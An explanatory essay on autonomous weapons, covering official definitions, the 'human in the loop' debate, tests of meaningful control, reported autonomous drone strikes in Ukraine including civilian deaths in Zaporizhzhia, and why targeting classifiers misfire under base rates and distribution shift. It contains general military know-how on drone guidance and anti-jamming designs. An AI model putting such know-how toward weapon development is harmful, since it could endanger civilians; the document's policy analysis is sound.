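# Why AI weapons are becoming harder to control, and how the same AI can help or harm

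## What autonomous weapons are and what controlling them means

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Some are simple and old, such as the landmine. Others are drones with a camera and a small computer that compares the camera's pictures with patterns learned from earlier ones. Armies now use drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Programs closely related to the AI in these drones also write ordinary software, help rescuers find missing people and help doctors read scans, so a government restricting the dangerous uses has to take care not to lose the helpful ones.

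Whether people are losing control of these weapons depends on what control consists of, which is easier to see by following a single attack from start to finish.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for a truck that carries a rocket launcher, somewhere along twenty kilometres of road. The first step is detection, in which a surveillance drone films the road and a vehicle shows up in the pictures. The next is identification, which means working out whether the vehicle is a truck, carries a launcher and belongs to the enemy. Somebody then has to decide whether to attack, with what and when, given who else is nearby. After the strike, the army assesses whether the weapon hit the right truck and whom else it hurt. US doctrine divides the pursuit of unplanned targets into slightly finer steps, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) lists as find, fix, track, target,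 engage and assess.

Software can take over some part of every step. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes a 2020 military demonstration in which a ground station called TITAN gathered data from many sources, a program called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and worked out their coordinates, and another program, FIRESTORM, paired each target with a weapon. Guidance software can also take over the last part of the strike. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after the data link failed, although operators did most of the flying until the final dive.

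Choosing the target is the most important step for control. It distinguishes four kinds of system that news reports often treat as the same.

| Kind of system | Who or what picks the target | Who or what guides the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled weapon | A person, usually watching through a camera | A person |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | Software, at least near the end |
| Autonomous weapon | Software, from whatever matches its target description | Software |
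| Decision-support system | Software proposes; a person formally decides | Nothing to guide: a separate weapon makes the strike |

### Two official definitions

Autonomous weapons have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. Two working definitions come up most often.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once a person switches the weapon on, a sensor reading (heat, sound, weight, movement, shape) triggers a strike when it matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does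 not choose the specific target, and probably will not know where or when the weapon will strike. The weapon need not contain any AI, because a pressure plate can serve as the sensor.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives the other definition. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The department also recognises supervised autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, but an operator can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

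The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, but they disagree about some borderline cases. The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon leaves them out of its directive. That disagreement is about scope, since a mine fits the American wording well enough. A homing torpedo is harder to classify. The crew fires it towards a ship, and after some distance its own sonar switches on and it steers towards what the sonar picks up. The Pentagon counts homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen ships are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The ICRC exempts weapons that lock on to a pre-defined target, but a torpedo that begins to search only after launch will attack any ship that matches its profile, which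 looks much like autonomy in the ICRC's sense. Under the American definition, the same torpedo would be an autonomous weapon if the crew fired it into a strait on the chance of meeting an enemy.

Newer weapons make the definitions even harder to apply. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected those targets. The directive accepts a particular formation as a target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank, and it doesn't specify how closely the group has to stay together. The way a weapon is used can also make it harder to classify. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can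 carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so a drone with the abilities of an autonomous weapon is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

Decision-support software falls outside both definitions. The ICRC explicitly excludes it, and the directive covers only weapon systems, which leaves out all three programs in the 2020 demonstration. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software which merges sensor data, selects targets and times the strikes is itself a weapon system. This is a reasonable argument where the human approval that follows is a formality. But it would require a definition of "weapon" wide enough to include programs that only sort information, and someone would then have to draw the line between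 sorting and targeting.

### The loop and its critics

Officers, politicians and journalists usually talk about "the loop" rather than the official categories. The loop is the cycle in which a system senses something, chooses a response and acts. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop attacks. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon operates without human approval or supervision. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. The expression dates back to at least 1965, when M. J. Pedelty used it in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no American rule requires a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one. The Pentagon's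 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the setting.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the idea of a loop altogether, partly because nobody can say where the loop begins. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. A driver using it is "in the loop" if the loop includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but "on the loop" if it covers only speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases.

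A worse fault is that "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator described the job as pressing a button, in a time close to the limit of human reactions. That operator counts as a human in the loop, and so does someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on and knows nothing else about the target.

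The vocabulary also focuses attention on the last person in the chain. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the collision on the crew's mistakes, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. Control of the steering had accidentally passed from one station to another, and the crew lost track of it. The crew were in the loop the whole time, but the people who designed the screens were outside it, and according to one news investigation none of the designers faced any known consequences.

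Many people who stop describing control in terms of a "loop" turn to "meaningful human control", the standard that people must understand, limit and be able to answer for a weapon's use of force. States have never agreed on its details, and Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks the word "meaningful" is much of the reason. Some take it to require a person to fire the weapon, while others count the work of an engineer who wrote the targeting code before the war as part of the control. Holland Michel also finds the standard too passive, since an army could satisfy it with a kill switch that nobody ever touches. He proposes "mindful" control instead, exercised by someone who is attentive, undistracted and ready to doubt both the machine and their own state of mind. This seems right as a demand on an operator, but it is less clear how an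 inspector would check for it, and it helps little once a weapon has flown out of contact.

### Four tests of control

The proposals for defining meaningful control do have a common core. DiNapoli sets side by side four of them, published between 2014 and 2017 by the ICRC, a Washington think tank and two campaigning groups, and they keep returning to the same few demands. Put as questions, these make four tests:

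- Can people **predict** what the weapon will do in the place where they mean to use it?
- Can they **limit** what it attacks, where and for how long?
- Can they **stop** it once it is running?
- Can they **establish afterwards** what happened and who answers for it?

American officials have repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", but the U.S. Department of Defense requires much the same things. Its weapons must work as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further instructions from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching them off, and the technology and data must be open to audit.

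The proposals disagree most about whether a person must be able to stop the weapon. Three of the four require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli considers this too strict, because states already use weapons that do not meet it, and would settle for a human who can understand and shape the outcome. The ICRC wants supervision and timely intervention, but its legal reasoning also shows how meeting one test can reduce the need for another. The laws of war bind people, and the person who activates an autonomous weapon makes the last human judgement. That person must therefore foresee every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a city for a day, but somebody perhaps can for one that watches an empty patch of sea for ten minutes. Tight limits make prediction feasible, and people have less need to be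 able to stop a weapon that is both predictable and tightly limited.

None of this guarantees that the weapon hits the right target, and people with full control also hit the wrong one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgement failed, but the last test was answered within minutes because Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been.

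### Weapons beyond recall are old

The landmine does worst on these tests. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, cites it as an early autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. The soldiers who lay it know where it is, but not who will step on it or in which year, and a child may set it off just as a soldier would. They cannot call it back, and by the time it explodes, there may be no record of who laid it. This history led states first to restrict anti-personnel mines and then to create a treaty that bans them.

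A homing torpedo without a control wire also cannot be recalled, yet few people describe it as out of control. It runs for minutes, through water that the crew chose, towards something the size of a ship, and the crew's log records who fired it. The danger is that it will hit a merchant vessel in the wrong place, and a careful captain can reduce that risk before launch.

Automatic ship-defence guns pick out incoming missiles and shoot at them faster than sailors could. They pass most of the tests easily because the gun stays on the ship, its range is short, few harmless objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile, and the crew can switch it off. Their weak point is that a supervisor has only seconds to react, and so is more likely to prevent the next burst than to stop the current one. In 2015, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this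 general type.

Loitering munitions, small aircraft with a warhead that circle until a target appears, are hard to classify because the name covers very different machines. A pilot steers some of them nearly all the way. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for radar signals by itself and dives at the transmitter. Its target profile is narrow and it can search only until its fuel runs out, but nobody knows at launch which radar it will hit. Whether anyone can call off such a weapon depends on the model and the radio link.

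So militaries gave up the last decision long before they had AI. Most of these weapons, except mines, remained tolerable because of how people used them. The ICRC says militaries usually use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It also says that many of the weapons stay in one place and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. AI makes that practice harder to maintain because it widens the target profile. An engineer can write down the speed of a missile or the frequency of a radar, but not "a truck with a launcher" or "an armed man", so a weapon that attacks such things needs software that has learned them from examples. With that software, armies can send autonomous weapons to places they used to keep them out of. Ramos contrasts the sky, which is orderly and nearly empty, with a street in a ruined city, where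 a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot.

### Classifiers, language models and dual use

The software that does the recognising is a classifier, a program that sorts what a sensor records into categories. To train one, engineers collect many pictures, and people label each one, for example as "truck", "tank" or "person". The program uses a great many adjustable numbers, set at first more or less at random, to turn each picture into a score for each label. A training procedure measures how far the scores are from the correct label, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the program on pictures that were not used in training. The finished program contains no definition of a truck. Given a new picture, it might put out 0.93 for "truck" and 0.04 for "bus", and a person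 has to choose the minimum score at which the weapon will treat a truck as found. Lowering this threshold reduces the number of missed trucks but increases the number of false alarms.

A language model learns from text by the same kind of adjustment. It is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. Further training on examples of good answers makes it follow instructions, so it can answer questions, draft plans and write code. Developers call it an agent when they connect it to tools, such as the ability to run programs, and let it work through a task in many steps. The defence contractor Scale AI already advertises "agentic warfare", in which agents draft courses of action for commanders. According to Just Security, this use doesn't fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories.

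Both techniques are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses and can help or harm. A classifier that finds people in heat-camera pictures can guide a rescue team to a lost hiker, and an army can connect its output to a weapon. The classifier can make the same mistakes in both uses, but they are less serious in a rescue, where mistaking a warm rock for a person wastes only an hour.

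## Lost radio links and the move of decisions onto the drone

Most attack drones in the war in Ukraine still have a pilot, who steers the drone into its target while watching video from its camera. Soldiers call the small ones FPVs, for "first-person view". One radio signal carries the video to the pilot, and another carries commands to the drone. An enemy can jam both by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies, so that the receivers can no longer pick out the real signals. The drone then drifts or crashes unless an onboard computer can take over some of the pilot's work. Whether the drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how much the computer takes over.

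### From jamming to onboard guidance

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so they disrupt a drone's signal in its last seconds of flight. Larger jammers with their own generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

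Some links fail without jamming because hills and buildings block radio waves, especially when a drone drops low to attack. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

Onboard final guidance deals with all of these problems. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the rest of the way. Bondar put that last stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). If the pilot marks the target when the drone is 500 metres away, the drone is still outside the portable jammer's range, and it no longer needs the pilot by the time it enters. The software also steers only briefly. Some of these systems can catch vehicles moving at 80 km/h, and a drone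 flying at least that fast covers a kilometre in 45 seconds or less.

This works only if the pilot can see the target at the moment of marking. Wide-area jamming or a ridge can cut the picture before then. One widely used Ukrainian system can hold the drone's height, speed and direction across a jammed zone, in the hope that the link comes back on the far side. If it doesn't, the only human choices left are those made before launch. Those are enough for a refinery or a bridge, which won't move, but a truck may have moved by the time the drone arrives. The army can load only a description of trucks and an area to search, so the software has to pick the target.

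Ukraine's long-range drones automate navigation, but people still choose the targets. The drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Onboard software finds the way by comparing the view below with stored satellite and terrain data. An operator of one model, the Lyutyi, described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages and said that a person mostly flies the final approach by hand, even against targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the drones stay connected to their operators at that distance.

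Another reason to let software choose, besides jamming, is that it could reduce the number of people needed for a strike. CSIS reported in June 2026 that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot for every drone. A perfect radio link would not reduce that number. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to move them out of direct combat. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law, described to Bondar a five-step plan that begins with final guidance, which the company already sells, and later adds software that finds targets by itself. The company hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Jamming therefore explains final guidance well, but it only partly explains the interest in drones that search for targets, because those drones would also require fewer people.

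### Following a target and searching for one

The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with foam and plywood wings, can follow a target picked by a person without software that identifies it. Bondar describes the ordinary version in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Once the operator has locked onto something, the onboard computer tracks a moving patch that stands out from its background and corrects the flight path to stay on it. The computer doesn't classify the patch or distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the operator must identify the target. If the radio link breaks after the lock, the drone continues towards an object that a person saw and chose less than a minute or so earlier.

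A searching drone needs a classifier because people have given it only a category of target and an area. They may have last seen the area well before launch, through another drone's camera, and people or vehicles may have arrived since. If the classifier makes a mistake, nobody is watching to catch it.

The two kinds of attack can look the same from the ground because in both, a drone with a camera dives without instructions. Even experts have trouble telling them apart on video. Reports from the maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, said an upgraded version had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that AI was steering the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Claims about autonomy are more convincing when someone has examined the hardware and code.

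### What the hit rates rest on

Articles about AI drones often report that onboard guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from Bondar's 2025 report, where she writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. They are the informed opinion of people who see many strikes, not the result of a trial comparing similar crews and targets with and without the software. Some of the interviewees' companies may also have been selling the software.

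The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. Operators at the front told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPVs usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. She says guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which matches a starting rate of about 20%. From 10%, the chance of success would rise seven- or eightfold. For a very skilled pilot, it would rise by a factor of 1.4 (from 50% to 70%) to 2.7 (from 30% to 80%). Guidance therefore seems to help weak pilots most, which fits her finding that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

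The report also says crews now use one or two guided drones per target, down from eight or nine. This adds little evidence because it nearly restates the change in hit rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Eight or nine drones per target therefore correspond to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5%, and a 75% hit rate corresponds to about 1.3 drones.

The 70–80% figure also depends on what counts as a hit. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak part of its armour. The figure describes drones whose pilot had already chosen the target, so it isn't evidence of how well a drone performs when it has to find one, although people could easily quote it that way.

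Even final guidance was rare at first. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them (0.5%) definitely had AI guidance. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025. Russia also adopted guidance, and by April 2026 every mass-produced version of its Molniya drone had a basic form of it. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 alone.

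### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported that Ukraine had let drones search for and kill people two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

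In his account, a Ukrainian team programmed ten quadcopters around mid-2024 to fly to the front line near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. There they switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched a set area for targets and attacked whatever it found. The drones had no link to anyone and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss news site Watson, adds that the drones destroyed a truck.

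The story depends entirely on Kokhanovskyy's account, and reports differ on how directly he was involved in the test. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his and reports that his company has not repeated the trial. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said that his present company took no part but that he has first-hand knowledge of the project. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Its official position, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The same article reports that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance systems that Ukraine buys in bulk, unless the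 ban covers only the choice of target.

Even if the account is accurate, it reveals little about how well the drones worked. Ten drones and a couple of bodies could mean that two drones hit and eight missed, or that eight found nothing to attack. Nobody watched the strikes, so the claim that these drones killed these men is inferred from bodies on an active battlefield, where many other things kill soldiers. There is also no comparison with ten piloted drones. Kokhanovskyy boasted of a weapon that attacks anything it finds, so somebody had to be certain beforehand that the area held no civilians or Ukrainian soldiers. This requirement may be one reason the test was not repeated.

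### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has much better evidence. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials believe Russian operators sent the drone to that station and left it to choose its final target there, using software that could recognise propane tanks. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths.

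The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on 24 August, and *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, lists the evidence for them. Investigators examined wreckage from this attack and from other Molniya strikes on the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. They contained small Nvidia computers, a civilian product that Russia can get through resellers. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could open its files. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said listed the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

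The missing antennas and the radio silence make it very unlikely that anyone was steering by radio. But a cruise missile can also fly in silence to a target that people chose in advance, and the terrain pictures fit that explanation just as well. Only the code suggests that the drone chose something for itself, and it is the hardest evidence for outsiders to check because the people who read it work for one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from pictures that the computers were its own, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Ukrainian explanation is still the most plausible, because investigators had found similar wreckage before July and could examine some drones that came down almost intact.

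A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose a propane tank there to hit, so how autonomous the drone was depends on whether the station or the tank counts as the target. Either way, the operators gave it less freedom than the drones near Bakhmut, which could reportedly attack anything in an area.

Of the four tests of control, the attack does worst on stopping. The drone had no antenna, so its operators could not have called it back, whatever they learned after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone exploded near sheltering civilians. A pilot with a working video feed might have seen them, though a Russian pilot attacking a petrol station in a city might not have turned away.

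The operators limited the attack to one station and, it seems, to one kind of object. These limits governed what the drone aimed at, but did not protect people near the tanks or along the last stretch of the route. The operators could foresee roughly where the drone would go, but not that it would fail to fly round a building, which is a simpler task than recognising a target. Nothing suggests that it mistook a person for a tank, so people who judge such weapons only by how well they recognise targets would miss this kind of failure.

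The last test, establishing what happened and who is accountable, had a mixed result. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log, which makes violations easier to deny. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia still learned a good deal, mainly because the Russians had left the computer readable. Ukraine encrypts the software on its own AI drones to stop Russia from copying it, so a victim of one of those drones would find it harder to learn what it was set to target. A list of object types also doesn't identify the person who sent the drone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim, which makes it difficult to prove that anyone intended these deaths.

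### Cables, pilots and how common full autonomy is

Jamming does not force armies to hand decisions to software, because they have at least one other way to keep a drone under control in a jammed area. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries the picture and the commands as light, which radio noise does not affect. The pilot can watch and steer until impact. Some radios also cope with jamming better than others. The German-made Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses in the hundreds, looks for a free frequency when an enemy jams the one it is on.

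The cable adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight, and it has to be as long as the route. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 km. Bondar concludes that the Molniya's onboard guidance resists jamming about as well as a cable does, without reducing range or payload. An army that chooses software over cable therefore gets a lighter drone with a longer range, but it can no longer change its decision in the last seconds of the flight.

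After the Bakhmut story, a Ukrainian commander told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, InternetUA reports. He has an interest in saying so and can speak only for his own unit, but his account agrees with Bondar's interviews in 2025 and with Meduza's description of the front in August 2026, when armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to follow targets an operator had already chosen.

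The strongest contrary evidence concerns the V2U, a Russian drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kg. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but had a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. Bondar judged in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. She also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence than the later wreckage, because drones recovered in the weeks after the incident still had modems, so an operator could have been involved.

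Two months after that judgement, Bondar and a colleague wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia had come closest. The two statements are compatible if the second applies a stricter standard. It refers to a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. The ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon is much less demanding. The late V2U probably meets that definition, and so, on one reading, did the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

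By that ordinary standard, full autonomy existed at the front in late 2026 but was uncommon and largely experimental. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said, and by late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's mid-November article arguing for a treaty named only the two incidents near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, although citing more killings would have helped its case. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so even a thousand autonomous attacks a month would be less than one percent of the total.

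Any such estimate could quickly go out of date. Hundreds of thousands of drones already have a camera, and a growing share have a computer that can follow a target. An army needs only different software, and perhaps a better computer costing a few hundred dollars, to make one of these drones search for a target. Small Wars Journal notes that military purchasing rules assume a weapon won't change after the army buys it, but an update a week later can greatly expand what a drone does.

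## Why a trained targeting system cannot be fully predicted

A drone that searches for its own targets can only be as predictable as the classifier that recognises them. Engineers know how often the classifier was right on their test images, but they can't tell from its millions of parameters how it will classify a muddy truck with its doors missing. The share of its alarms that are false can also vary greatly from place to place, even when the software stays the same.

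### From a picture to an attack

A computer stores a picture as a grid of dots, with three numbers for the colour of each dot. Targeting software usually relies on a detector, a kind of classifier that draws a box round each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score. If the score for a box labelled "truck" reaches the threshold, the minimum needed to count as a detection, an autonomous weapon steers towards it, while a semi-autonomous one might highlight it for the operator. If a truck's score is too low, the weapon flies on, and probably nobody learns that it missed the truck.

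The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) accepted scores as low as 0.35 when they used a detector to draw boxes around military vehicles in edited pictures. People then checked the boxes, so a false one only took time to correct. A weapon that attacks without a human check would need a much higher threshold, and would miss more real targets as a result.

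In a hypothetical example, drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. At a medium threshold, the software detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. It therefore flags 95 real targets and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms are wrong. The other rows of the table show what might happen at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Real targets flagged (of 100) | Other objects flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are right |
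|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| Middle | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| High | 80 | 10 | 89% |

With an error rate of 1%, the software would wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,900 objects that aren't targets, and there are only 100 real targets to find. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then the share of alarms that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). In a city with 10 targets among 10,000 objects, the middle threshold would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. In a tank column where half the objects are targets, 99% of the alarms would be correct. A commander therefore can't use a manufacturer's accuracy figure to work out how many flagged objects are real targets without also knowing roughly how common targets are in the area.

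Real systems have the same problem. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tests a way to protect ports from explosive drone boats that look like ordinary craft. A camera classifies each boat, and software checks whether its movement on radar is normal for that type. The test combined recorded ship traffic with simulated attacks. One check flagged 94–95% of direct, moderately fast attacks by boats posing as pleasure craft. Combined with a second check, it raised false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. If one approach in 1,000 were an attack, the port would get about 50 false alarms for each real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm sends a patrol boat to investigate, but not if it fires a gun.

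### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

All these calculations assume that the detector makes mistakes as often in use as it did in testing. If conditions have changed, which engineers call distribution shift, it may make far more. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example from 2021, reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well on pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%. Raising the threshold prevents few such errors, because the wrong answers also have high scores.

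Detectors have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still have this weakness. Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch defence research institute TNO, trained one on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on camouflaged ones, using a standard measure that combines finding the vehicle, drawing a box around it and naming its type. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which a vehicle was still easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90, American M1A2 and German Leopard 2 tanks, and a weapon that confused them could attack its own side.

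The researchers then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9, closing a little less than half of the gap, without making the detector worse on ordinary vehicles. Covering parts of the vehicles with plain black bars raised the score to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The method works for changes that somebody has thought of. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes a similar finding, that training on bad-weather pictures generally works better than cleaning up each picture before it reaches the detector.

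Training on the wrong kind of picture can also make a detector less accurate. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested freely available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on footage from military sites in France and Norway, some of it obscured by snow, rain or trees. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. None reached an average precision of 30%, and for small objects seen from the air, none exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it at ground level. These figures somewhat understate the detectors' accuracy, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. Even so, the team, which included engineers from several arms companies, concluded that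 a capable military detector still needs military training pictures.

Figures for systems in service are scarce. Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding targets in images, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Newer versions may do better. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they leave the final decision to an operator because of the danger to civilians.

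Like weather, fighting changes what a drone's camera records. A wrecked tank may still look enough like a working one to attract a second drone, and shelling may change a tank's appearance so much that the software misses it even though it can still fire. Soldiers also weld cages onto their vehicles or put up decoys.

A targeting system may also attack civilians who drive military-looking vehicles. If a farmer buys an old army truck, the detector may correctly identify it as an army truck, but attacking it would still be wrong. Better recognition can't solve this problem, because the picture doesn't show who owns the truck. The problem can become a form of distribution shift if armies owned nearly all such trucks in the training pictures, but farmers own many of those in the area of the attack.

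Engineers can also monitor a detector in use for signs that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that people usually judge such monitoring tools by their accuracy and overlook how long the tools take to reach a decision. A rescue drone that spends an hour over a forest has time to wait for the result, but an attack drone may have less than a minute between finding a target and hitting it. If the attack drone has no radio link, nobody receives the warning.

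### Deceiving the camera

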